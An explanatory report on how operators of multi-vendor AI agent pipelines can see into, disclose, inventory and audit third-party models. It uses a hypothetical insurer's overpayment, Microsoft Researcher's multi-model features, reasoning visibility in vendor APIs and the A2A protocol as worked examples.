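# Monitoring third-party models in AI agent pipelines built from several vendors' systems

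## What a mixed-vendor pipeline is and who can see into it

A mixed-vendor pipeline is a software system in which AI models or agents from several companies pass work to one another. One model may plan a task, another read documents and a third check the result before anyone acts on it. The operator, the organisation that assembles and runs the pipeline, answers to customers and regulators for what it does. But other companies developed the models and often run them too, so much of the work happens on machines the operator cannot see into.

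### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model takes in text and generates text in reply, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. Many models also accept images, so they can read a scanned invoice, for example. A model by itself can only produce output, so it cannot open a file or move money.

An agent is a model with software around it that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop, in which the model generates a plan, the software carries out an action, and the result goes back to the model as new input. It calls the software that runs this loop the harness.

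A model acts by generating a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its details, such as a payment function with a payee and an amount. The harness executes each tool call, so whoever runs the harness can keep a copy. The linked records of the steps taken for one request form a trace.

A component is a model or agent in the pipeline, together with the service through which the operator reaches it. Some components have no loop. For example, a model that receives an invoice and returns the amount in a single step is not an agent under Reid and colleagues' definition, but its mistakes still pass down the pipeline.

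Complex networks of cooperating agents are still uncommon in business. When Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found few organisations that deliberately connected agents across business functions. The customer-facing systems they describe more often work in stages, with one component finishing before the next starts. This design is also easier to follow. The findings come from a selection of firms rather than a survey.

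### How another company's model gets in

The most direct way to use a third-party model in a pipeline is through the vendor's API. The operator's software sends input to the servers of the vendor, which both developed the model and runs it, and receives the output. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Only the large AI developers and some Chinese companies ran their own models, so a company that sells an agent usually gets the model from another company.

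The vendor of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The operator can run the model on its own machines or pay a host, a company that runs models on its servers. The host then sees the operator's requests to a model it did not train, while the vendor that trained the model never sees them.

An operator can also buy a finished agent from outside. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from the API case in a footnote. If a vendor only runs the model behind an organisation's agent, the two are jointly deploying one agent, but an agent that another organisation governs is a separate party to the work. This distinction affects what the operator can see. An operator that runs its own harness sees the tool calls that pass through it, whereas an outside agent makes its tool calls in its supplier's software, and the operator sees what the supplier chooses to show. Of the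 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found 10 that gave detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and 6 that showed only summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces.

In the last and least conspicuous route, a model comes embedded in a product that the operator bought for another reason. HubSpot, which sells customer relations software, offers agents under the name Breeze. Customers fill in templates, and the product automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product of platform and customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

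One of these routes can contain another. An outside agent may call a model through another vendor's API or run an open-weight model through a hosting provider, so more companies may handle a request than the operator has contracts with.

### A claim for 4,200 euros

A hypothetical insurer might use such a pipeline to settle claims for car repairs. Vendor A's model, which runs on A's own servers, is the planner. It receives the claim, distributes the work and issues the payment call at the end. An open-weight model that vendor B published and host H runs receives the garage's invoice and returns the amount and a few other fields. Vendor C's agent receives the repair description and the price, and returns an opinion on whether the price is normal. Vendor D's model, which the insurer reaches through D's API, is the reviewer model, which examines the draft decision before the insurer's software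 acts on it. If the reviewer model approves, the payment goes out with no human involved.

A policyholder sends in an invoice for 4,200 euros, and the insurer pays 42,000. No component reports an error. The accounts department finds the overpayment at the end of the month.

This could have happened in several ways. The invoice reader may have returned 42,000, or it may have returned 4,200 and the planner's payment call added a zero. Vendor C's agent may have objected to the price in a sentence that had no effect on the planner's next output. The reviewer model may have approved the wrong amount, or it may have approved 4,200 before the figure changed. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange fixed fields, such as a claim number and a claim amount, instead of free prose. That would make the hand-offs much easier to read afterwards, but it wouldn't rule out the error, because 42,000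 is also a valid entry in an amount field.

Real insurers are close to this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in power cuts. Of its seven agents, one plans, five check data security, cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount, and an audit agent writes a summary for a human, who makes the payment decision. The article does not name the models behind the agents. In Germany, however, Allianz processed 49.7% of its pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The invented insurer uses several agents, like the Australian system, and pays automatically, like the German one, but spreads its components across more companies than Allianz describes.

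### Who holds what

The insurer, as operator, holds the instructions it wrote, the data it sent, the replies, the planner's tool calls and the bank record. Vendors A and D hold their models' weights and training data, and their own server logs. They know only the part of the claim that crossed the boundary, the point where data passes from one organisation's systems to another's. Vendor A could not tell whether the invoice was misread unless it had received the invoice itself.

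Vendor B knows more than anyone about how it trained the invoice reader, but it knows nothing about this invoice, which only host H received. Vendor C has its agent's instructions and intermediate steps, and may also have a contract with another vendor that the insurer has never heard of.

The policyholder, who is the end user here, has the paper invoice and an unexpected bank balance. End users may not know that AI had a part in the decision. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI system. An outside auditor starts with less information than any of these parties and depends on what they choose to share or must share under a law or contract.

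### Degrees of access

Researchers call these positions black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different outputs. White-box access is full access, including the weights, the computations inside the model and the ability to train it further.

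Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define grey-box access differently. An investigator has it when they hold a deployed system's logs, instructions, document stores and tool-call records but not the model's weights or training data. Their typical case is a company that deploys someone else's model. The two definitions are compatible because the "box" is a model in the 2024 paper and the whole deployed system in theirs. The insurer therefore has black-box access to vendor A's model and grey-box access to its own pipeline.

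Vendor B's model shows why it helps to grade each component separately. Anyone can download and study its published weights, which comes close to white-box access, though the training data are missing. But the copy that read the invoice ran on host H's servers, and the insurer had only black-box access to it, like any other customer.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a scenario throughout their paper to show how much access affects an investigation. A financial advice firm deploys an outside agent, which begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare logs and re-run the parts it controls. The model's provider can test whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to infer the cause from them, with much less confidence. The scenario is hypothetical, but the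 same reasoning applies fairly well to the insurer.

Someone with black-box access can still test the model by sending the same invoice again. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists the ease of repeated querying as a strength of black-box audits and argues that auditors need at least black-box access, though others consider that too little. The test is weaker for a past event. If the invoice reader returns 4,200 today, the host may have changed the model since the event, or the same model may produce different output on different runs.

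The table sets out the insurer's position, assuming it logged everything that entered and left its own systems. The third column corresponds to what the 2024 paper on audits calls outside-the-box access, meaning information about how a company developed and deployed a system, provided in documents and statements. The last column lists what an ordinary customer cannot determine with the access it has.

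| Component | The insurer can read | It has only another company's word for | It cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: vendor A's model on A's servers | The instructions and claim data it sent, the replies, and each tool call, including the amount in the payment call | Which version of the model answered; how A trained and tested it | What computation inside the model produced the amount |
| Invoice reader: vendor B's open-weight model on host H's servers | The invoice image it sent, the fields that came back, and the weights B published | That H ran those weights unaltered, and with which settings | What happened on H's machines between image and reply |
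| Price checker: vendor C's agent | The question it sent and the opinion that came back | Which models the agent runs on, which price sources it used, and who else received the data | Whether C's account of the agent's steps is complete |
| Reviewer: vendor D's model on D's servers | The draft decision it sent, the approval, and any reasons given with it | Which version answered; whether D built it from the same base model as A's | Whether the stated reasons describe what produced the approval |

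Without those logs, the second column shrinks to whatever the vendors and the host happen to have kept.

### Watching, checking and judging

Access is useful for different jobs, and people often confuse their names. Monitoring means watching a system in operation. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes it as observing a deployed system for changes that may make it less reliable, such as unusual outputs or a shift in the incoming data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes it as lasting from deployment until the system goes out of service. At the insurer, tracking average payouts on a chart would count as monitoring.

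A chart cannot stop anything, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that detection without any usable power to intervene may leave the hazard in place. A check has that power because it sits in the path of the work and can hold, change or refuse it. The same rule can be used for monitoring or checking. "Flag any payment larger than the invoice" is monitoring if the software logs the problem and pays anyway, and checking if the payment waits for the result. Vendor D's reviewer model was a check, since the payment depended on its approval, but it failed.

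Auditing means judging a system against a standard. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) describes it as determining whether a system complies with regulatory, governance and ethical requirements. Writers disagree about when it takes place. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place auditing before deployment and call investigations after an incident forensics, while *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes the reconstruction of incidents in auditing. Whether a review applies a standard seems a better test of whether it is an audit than when it takes place. If the standard required only that a second model review each payment, and one did, an auditor could even find that the insurer had complied.

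All of this work relies on logs. Good practice for deployed AI is still developing. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment. The resulting report from the US standards institute, NIST (2026), records repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

The insurer is 37,800 euros short and has to explain why. It needs to establish which models handled the claim, including any that vendor C used without mentioning them, and whether they were the ones named in the contracts. It also needs to know what each component received and returned, and in what order, so it can work out which one introduced the extra zero and whether another should have caught it. If vendor A's logs and the insurer's own show different amounts, the insurer needs to know who can prove which record is right.

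## Being told which models are inside

To work out which component added the zero, the insurer first needs to know which models handled the claim, and it will have to get most of that information by asking. Disclosure means a supplier states which models its product uses. Verification means the operator tests that statement, for instance by statistically comparing the model's answers with those of the model the supplier named. If host H returns the invoice fields with the name of vendor B's model, H has disclosed the model, but it could attach the same name to a different model's output.

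A model name in a log is the supplier's own statement, even if a version number and timestamp next to it make it look like a measurement. The name is still worth having, because without it the operator has to guess which model is in use. If the name later turns out to be false, the operator can show what the supplier claimed.

Disclosures also differ in how specific they are. A supplier may name a family of models, such as GPT, which OpenAI has been extending for years, or a single release, such as GPT-5.2. It may also name only the company that receives the data and not the model that processes it. Microsoft has made all three kinds of disclosure about its Researcher agent, and has changed the product's terms several times since September 2025.

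### One report from two vendors

Researcher is part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft sells with Word, Excel and its other office software. It takes a question, searches the web and the customer's files, and writes a report. Microsoft runs the harness, so the customer sees only the steps Microsoft chooses to show.

On 30 March 2026 Microsoft introduced two features that combine models from different vendors. The launch post, gauravanand's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), says the first, Critique, divides the work between two models. One plans the research, searches repeatedly and writes a draft. A second checks whether the draft's sources are reputable, whether it covers everything the user asked for, and whether each key claim has a precise citation. This second model then writes an improved report, which goes to the user.

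Microsoft says the reviewer is meant to strengthen the report without becoming a second author. But the reviewer generates the final text, so a wrong figure could come from either the first model's draft or the reviewer's rewrite. Vendor D's reviewer model at the insurer has a narrower job, since it only approves or rejects a decision.

The launch post says that Critique uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not which drafts and which reviews. In the product roadmap, Microsoft (2026) says that GPT drafts and Claude, Anthropic's model family, reviews. Reuters' *Microsoft unveils AI upgrades, rolls out Copilot Cowork to early users* gives the same order and adds that Microsoft expects to let GPT review Claude's drafts as well. Once it does, knowing that Critique uses GPT and Claude will no longer be enough for a customer to tell which model wrote the first version.

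The second feature, Council, gives the same question to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model at the same time. Each writes a complete report, and the user can read both, so they can easily see which vendor's model made a particular claim. A third model, which Microsoft calls the judge, compares the reports and writes a cover letter on where they agree and differ. Neither the launch post nor Microsoft's help page for users, *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, names the judge model, even though a reader in a hurry may read only its cover letter.

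The help page and Microsoft's notice to administrators differ on when Critique runs. According to the help page, it runs automatically under the "Auto" setting, which is the default once a customer has allowed Anthropic's models. The notice, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), says that it runs when the user selects "Critique" from the menu. An administrator who read only the notice could reasonably conclude that staff would get two-vendor reports only on request. The notice also says that neither Critique nor Model Council has its own switch, so an organisation that allows Claude reports in Researcher gets both.

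### Microsoft's test of Critique

The evidence that Critique improves reports comes from Microsoft itself, which used DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in 10 subject areas. Researchers from the AI search company Perplexity and from academia introduced DRACO in February 2026. A judge model grades each report against task-specific criteria for factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citations.

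According to gauravanand, Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points more than Perplexity's Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original DRACO paper. The standard error was 1.9 points. Microsoft also gives the gap as 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57.4 and 50.4.

The 13.88% measures the gap between Critique and another company's product, not the benefit of adding a reviewer. Microsoft separately compared Critique with Researcher running on a single model. Critique scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas, all except academic questions and "needle-in-a-haystack" tasks.

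Microsoft ran every task five times and followed the published grading procedure. However, it took the competing systems' scores from the DRACO paper, and its judge was GPT-5.2, from the same vendor as the drafting model. The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* notes that the comparison omits OpenAI's newer Deep Research, based on GPT-5. Microsoft's post also gives no result for GPT reviewing its own draft, so the gain may come from the second pass rather than the second vendor.

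Microsoft gives exact versions for the judge and for the model behind Perplexity's system, but not for the two models inside Critique. A customer therefore can't tell whether a report came from the combination of models that Microsoft tested.

Both features started as previews for members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and still required membership in August 2026, according to the help page. In the spring, Microsoft had scheduled both for general release in July, with Critique's date listed on its roadmap. In August it postponed Critique to December, and in late November the roadmap still listed Critique as in development.

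### Whose terms cover the second model

When Microsoft (2025) first offered Claude in Researcher, in September 2025, customers had to opt in and accept a different contract. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* quotes Microsoft's warning that customers who chose Claude would share their data with Anthropic, for processing "outside all Microsoft‑managed environments and audit controls". Anthropic's product terms and data protection agreement applied instead of Microsoft's.

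In January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's contract with the customer. Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers but left it off in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Claude fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data in the EU and EFTA, which appears to be the reason for the exception. An entry dated 7 January 2026 in Microsoft's *Change log* for the commitment adds Anthropic's models to the continuing data transfers.

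Under the new contract, the model still ran on machines outside Microsoft. Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*, explains that the data went to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States. OpenAI's models ran in Azure, Microsoft's own cloud. The draft and final text of a Critique report therefore came from different companies' servers.

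The defaults kept moving during 2026.

| From | Is Claude on by default? | Whose terms apply | Where processing takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No, the customer opts in | Anthropic's | Outside Microsoft's environments |
| January 2026 | Yes for most commercial customers; no in the EU, EFTA and UK | Microsoft's, with Anthropic as subprocessor | On Anthropic's servers, outside the EU Data Boundary |
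| Late March 2026 | Also yes in some Office apps for new EU, EFTA and UK customers | Microsoft's | Outside the EU Data Boundary |
| 9 December 2026, as announced | Also yes in the EU and EFTA, unless the customer has switched it off or limited it to certain users | Microsoft's | Inside the EU Data Boundary for EU and EFTA customers |

In March, Microsoft introduced a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer, and turned it on for European customers who joined after 25 March. This setting could be on while the general Anthropic setting was off, so an administrator who checked only the general setting could have missed that Claude was enabled.

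On 5 November, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) promised European processing by the end of the year and described the Claude setting as off by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reported that Microsoft would turn the setting on from 9 December for customers who had never made a choice. *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (erik365.blog, 2026) adds that customers who had allowed Claude only in the Office apps would move to "All users" on the same day unless they chose otherwise. A European company that recorded "no Claude" based on the first post would have to correct its records within weeks, even if it had changed nothing itself.

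Some of Anthropic's models remain outside this arrangement. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted by Topedia Blog, advanced models such as Claude Fable 5 require Anthropic to retain data. Anthropic stores that data outside Microsoft's customer agreement, much as in 2025. These models stay off unless an administrator allows them. Claude in Copilot can therefore come under two different sets of terms, depending on the model.

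Customers got better contractual protection in January 2026, but the setting that allows Claude also changed from opt-in to on by default. Under the opt-in, an administrator had to agree to send data to Anthropic before anyone could use Claude. Now an administrator can miss that information, because it is in documentation they may never open.

Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors and lets customers subscribe to notices of changes. But the list covers companies that may process customer data, not the models in a product. Microsoft does not count OpenAI as a subprocessor, because it runs OpenAI's models on its own machines. For a Critique report, a customer relying on the list would learn about the company behind the reviewer but not the company behind the draft. Microsoft does include Fireworks AI, which runs other companies' open models, among its AI subprocessors, so in this report's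 terms the list identifies hosts more reliably than vendors.

### A field for the model's name

The most useful disclosure for someone investigating a past report would be a model name in the record of that report. When an organisation has auditing turned on, Microsoft records each use of Copilot, including the user, the time, the application and the files that Copilot opened. Microsoft's documentation for these records lists a field called ModelTransparencyDetails, for the model's name, version and provider.

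Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, checked in November 2025 whether the records for Copilot's Researcher agent showed which model had processed a request. He describes the test in Office 365 IT Pros' *Auditing Claude Usage with the Copilot Researcher Agent*. He first put several questions to Researcher using GPT-5, the default, to see what normal records looked like, then switched to Claude and compared the records. They named the agent but not the model.

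Redmond noticed that Claude runs tended to produce more messages. He wrote a script that searched 90 days of records and marked an entry as "likely use of Claude LLM" if it listed no sources and had more than three messages. For a while he also thought that missing sources were a sign of Claude, until he saw a Claude run that listed its sources. He called the results imperfect and based largely on intuition. They would be a poor basis for telling a regulator which company's model had handled a document.

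The terms, at least, have changed since Redmond ran his test. The September 2025 terms, with their warning about audit controls, still applied then, but Microsoft's own terms have covered Claude since January. The model field was in the documentation by February 2026, but the documentation gives no date for it, so it is unclear whether the field existed when he looked.

It is unclear whether Researcher fills in the field. Microsoft describes it as one of the properties common to Copilot records but gives no sample value for it, though it does for most of the others. A customer could check fairly quickly by running one report with GPT selected, one with Claude and one on Auto, and then reading the three records.

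The Auto record would be the most interesting because Microsoft defines the field as holding "the name of the model used", in the singular, but a Critique report uses two. If the record named only GPT, it would be accurate but would leave out the model that generated the final text. Microsoft's message count wouldn't help, because both models contribute to every such report.

Microsoft says that Copilot shows an indicator when Claude is in use. That helps the person reading the answer, but probably not an auditor six months later. Berry also found in June 2026 that it was "not always clear which model is used for some features". He reports that Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks across the Office apps, does not work in an organisation that has disabled Anthropic. An administrator could therefore get some evidence of which features depend on Anthropic by turning it off and seeing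 what stops working. This check is crude and inconvenient, but it doesn't rely on a label.

### Component inventories

Software companies faced a similar problem before language models, because most programs contain libraries written by other people. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, every company that uses it needs to know. Many companies therefore keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the parts in a product with their versions and suppliers. An AI or machine-learning bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

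Two open formats are in wide use. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has had an entry type for machine-learning models since version 1.5, published in 2023. The entry can include a model card with the model's task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added separate sections for AI and for datasets in version 3.0, published in 2024. Its AI section has fields for the type of model, how the developer trained it, its limitations and an assessment of its safety risk. Its dataset section includes how the data was collected and its known biases.

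Vendor B's open-weight model would be the easiest entry for the insurer to write. The weights are files, so the insurer can record the exact version and a hash, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if anyone alters them. The insurer can then check its own download against the hash, but this check doesn't cover the copy of the weights on host H's machines.

The insurer has no file to hash for Vendor A's planner. It can list the planner in CycloneDX as an outside service, with the provider's name, the address the insurer sends requests to and the kinds of data it sends. Vendor A supplies everything else in the entry.

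The insurer would find it even harder to list the models in Vendor C's agent, because C assembled it. C may call a model from another vendor. It may also have taken an open-weight model, known as the base model, trained it further on repair prices and renamed it. Both formats can record that one model was built from another, but a blank field could mean that C built the model from scratch or that C preferred not to say.

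The base model matters even when C has changed it a lot. Weaknesses in the original may survive the further training, and its licence may restrict what C can do with it. The base model also affects how much weight the insurer should give to agreement between components. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on the same few model families, so two products with different names and suppliers may well share a model. If vendor C's price checker ran on vendor A's planner model, its checks would probably be less independent of the planner.

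Even a complete inventory describes a product at only one moment. This works reasonably well for an ordinary library, which stays the same until someone releases a new version of the program and can update the inventory at the same time. A hosted model can change without a new release on the customer's side. Vendors often offer a general model name that always points to the latest version, so the insurer's software could keep sending the same name while a different model processes its requests.

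By August 2024, Copilot already combined several models, matched them to individual features and changed them when a better one became available, as bensum (2024) told customers who had asked which models Microsoft used. Microsoft later said that model updates need no action from administrators. This saves them work, but it also gives them no particular reason to correct the inventory.

Routing makes it harder to know which model is in use, because a routing service chooses a model for each request, perhaps by difficulty, cost or which servers are free. Endicott's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* describes how users of Word, Excel and PowerPoint can let Copilot choose among GPT, Claude and xAI's Grok. Grok was a new addition, initially for Frontier members and not available in the EU, EFTA or the UK, so an inventory from a month earlier would have missed it. An updated inventory could list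 all three model families correctly and still not show which one handled a particular document.

The insurer therefore needs two records. Its inventory should list the models each supplier may use and the date the supplier confirmed them. The log of each claim should include the model name and version returned with every reply. Comparing the two would show whether vendor A had moved the planner to a version the insurer never approved, and on which day. If the change came a week before the payment of 42,000 euros, the insurer would have a specific question to ask vendor A. If the log shows the approved version, the insurer still has only vendor A's word that this model produced the replies.

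## What a hosted component hides

Even if vendor A ran the approved planner on the day of the 42,000-euro payment, the insurer would have only part of what the planner generated, because A's servers don't send everything back.

| Layer | Can the operator read it? | What the insurer has for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | Yes | The claim data it sent and every reply |
| Tool calls the operator runs | Yes, with every detail the model filled in | The payment call, with payee and amount |
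| Tool calls on the vendor's servers | Only as far as the vendor reports them | Perhaps a search query or a list of sources |
| The vendor's own instructions to the model | Only if the vendor publishes or returns them | Probably nothing |
| Safety filters | The outcome, but seldom the rule behind it | A refusal, sometimes with a category |
| Hidden reasoning | No, though often a summary | A summary, an encrypted block, a token count, or some of these |
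| Activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request | No | Nothing |
| Weights | Only if the vendor publishes them | Nothing |

The insurer's harness executes the payment call, so its logs contain the exact amount. But if vendor A's servers ran a web search before answering, the insurer would depend on A to report the query and the pages it found. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vendor could swap a live tool for a cheaper one, or make up a plausible result without calling any tool. Vendor C's price opinion could therefore cite a parts database that C's agent never queried.

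A vendor can also place its own instructions, often called a system prompt, ahead of the operator's. If A had told its model how to format amounts of money, the insurer might see the formatting without knowing what caused it.

Safety filters sometimes leave a visible sign. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, several recent Claude models may refuse a request that tries to draw their internal reasoning into the answer, and the refusal carries the category "reasoning_extraction". An insurer that told its planner to write out all its thinking for auditors could trigger this refusal and get no decision on the claim.

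### How vendors return reasoning

Hidden reasoning is text that a model generates before its answer, which the vendor withholds or only summarises. The model may use this text to try several approaches, abandon some of them and check intermediate results. Vendors also call it thinking or chain of thought.

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. In late November 2026, no setting in Anthropic's API returned the raw thinking. The operator could ask for a summary, which a different model wrote, or receive a thinking block with an empty text field. A third option, in beta, added short progress updates between tool calls.

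Anthropic's newer models return the empty field by default. An operator that moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 without changing this setting would lose the summaries from its logs and get no error message. The operator also cannot turn thinking off on Opus 5.5. A missing thinking block is hard to interpret, because the model may have skipped thinking on a simple request, or the API may have silently disabled it when the operator changed the thinking setting partway through a series of tool calls.

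OpenAI's arrangement was similar in June 2026, when GPT-5.5 was its recommended model. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the API does not expose raw reasoning, and it includes a summary only if the operator asks for one. Some organisations must verify their identity with OpenAI first. Every response includes the number of reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that vendors bill for. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the operator can pay for a response with no visible answer.

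In the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff confirms that the older o3 model sometimes omitted the reasoning summary even when asked for one, particularly when the request included tools. A planner's requests nearly always include tools.

For Gemini, Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes optional thought summaries and a count of thinking tokens. It says that Google's own console shows the "full thinking process" but later describes that view as summarised, so an operator shouldn't assume that the console shows the raw text. According to *Gemini가 생각 중*, a Korean edition of Google's developer guide, each thought step always has an encrypted signature, but its summary may be empty.

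If a model's weights are published, however, a host can return its raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that run gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, how to handle its raw reasoning, and says that OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer theirs for now. If vendor B's invoice reader generates reasoning, host H could return all of it. To get that reasoning, the insurer would only need to choose a host that returns it or run the model itself.

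### Storing text that only the vendor can read

While processing a claim, the planner reasons, generates a call for the invoice fields, and stops until the insurer's software supplies them. To continue from the same point, vendor A's servers need the earlier reasoning, so either vendor A has to keep it or the insurer has to send it back.

OpenAI offers two ways to carry a model's reasoning from one request to the next. An operator can refer to an earlier response by its identifier, and OpenAI supplies the reasoning it has stored. If the operator has told OpenAI not to store responses, or has a zero-data-retention agreement, it must instead request an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which it cannot read, and store that copy to send with the next request.

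Anthropic puts an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in a field called the signature. When the operator sends the block back, Anthropic's servers decrypt the signature and rebuild the reasoning for the model. They ignore anything the operator writes in the empty text field. AWS's *Thinking encryption* adds that the signature verifies that Claude generated the block, so an operator cannot pass off its own text as the model's thinking. Google enforces the return of signatures more strictly on its Gemini 3 models. According to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, the operator must return them even at the lowest thinking level, and a request missing a required one produces an error.

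Operators don't always realise what their logs contain. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had saved on his computer. He found a 600-character signature and no text.

If vendor A works the same way, the insurer's archive may contain the planner's complete reasoning about the 42,000 euros, but only A can decrypt it. It would be sensible to keep the encrypted block exactly as it arrived, because an archive that saves only readable text would discard it, and under a zero-retention agreement there may be no other copy. The insurer should settle in advance, in the contract, whether A would decrypt an old block to help investigate a payment.

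### How much of the text the operator reads

Suppose the planner generated 300 tokens of visible output for the claim, including the payment call, and 4,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. The insurer can read 300 of the 4,300 tokens, or about 7%.

A 200-token summary gives the insurer 500 tokens to read, but if a second model wrote the summary, as at Anthropic, the planner still wrote only 300 of them.

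The share of a model's output that the operator can read varies a lot with the model and the task. If a model generates r hidden tokens for every visible one, the operator can read 1 ÷ (1 + r) of the total. Sun and colleagues measured r at about 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 46 for o3-mini, both from 2025, so the operator could read roughly 4% and 2% of their output. An example response in OpenAI's documentation has 1,024 reasoning tokens among 1,186 output tokens, so the operator could read 14%.

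These shares of the text don't measure its importance. Hidden reasoning can include repetition and abandoned ideas, while the 300 visible tokens include the payment call that cost the insurer 37,800 euros. If the insurer's logs show 4,200 going into the planner and 42,000 coming out, it can locate the error without the reasoning. But the reasoning might explain the error. For example, it might show that the planner received the amount as 4200.0 and lost the decimal point, in which case the insurer could correct the format instead of replacing the model.

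### Agents that need not show their work

An outside agent, such as vendor C's price checker, can hide more than a model does because it also has tools, a memory and a plan for the task. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a common set of rules for agents from different companies to delegate work to each other. Google published it in April 2025, and its first stable version dates from March 2026. It is easy to confuse with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how an agent uses a tool.

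*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes four objects. An agent card is a small file that states who provides an agent, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a current state and a history. A message carries text, files, links or structured data between agents. An artifact is the output of a task.

The insurer's planner would read vendor C's card, find a skill for checking car repair prices, and send a message with the repair description and the price. C's server would open a task, report its state as "submitted", then "working", then "completed", and return the opinion in an artifact. If C's agent needed more information, the task would stop at "input required". The insurer could log all of this with timestamps.

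The insurer would not learn what happened between "working" and "completed". According to Ghumare, the calling agent does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This is deliberate. Under "Opaque Execution", the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* provides for agents to cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The protocol doesn't forbid disclosure, so C could put its sources in the artifact if the insurer asked. But an agent that discloses nothing about its methods still complies with the protocol.

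The card doesn't identify the model either. The sample card in Ghumare's guide has fields for the provider, the agent's version and its skills, but none for the model behind it, so C could replace the model without changing the card.

The task state "completed" means only that C's agent finished. If the agent concluded that 42,000 euros was absurd for a dented door, its objection would be in the artifact, and the state would still be "completed". Software that checked only the state would go on to pay. For a quick request, C's server may reply with a single message instead of creating a task, and then the insurer has no task history to log.

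### Why vendors hide the steps

Vendors hide a model's reasoning and an agent's steps partly because of competition. Another company could train its own model to imitate exposed reasoning, a practice known as distillation, and an agent's steps reveal the workflow that its vendor sells. Vendors also have security reasons. Sun and colleagues accept that exposed steps could help attackers get past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the company's reason for showing reasoning only in summary.

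IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents opacity as a benefit for data privacy and intellectual property. For example, Vendor C's agent might retain prices from other insurers' claims, which it shouldn't show to this insurer. Raw reasoning can also be long and muddled. Hiding the internals lets a vendor replace a model or tool without forcing customers to change their software.

The privacy argument seems weak for the insurer's own claim. The planner's reasoning about this invoice was presumably based mostly on data the insurer had sent, so hiding it protects vendor A's methods more than anyone's personal details. The trade-secret argument is better, but it applies mainly to showing reasoning to every customer, and much less to letting an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement read the reasoning for one disputed payment.

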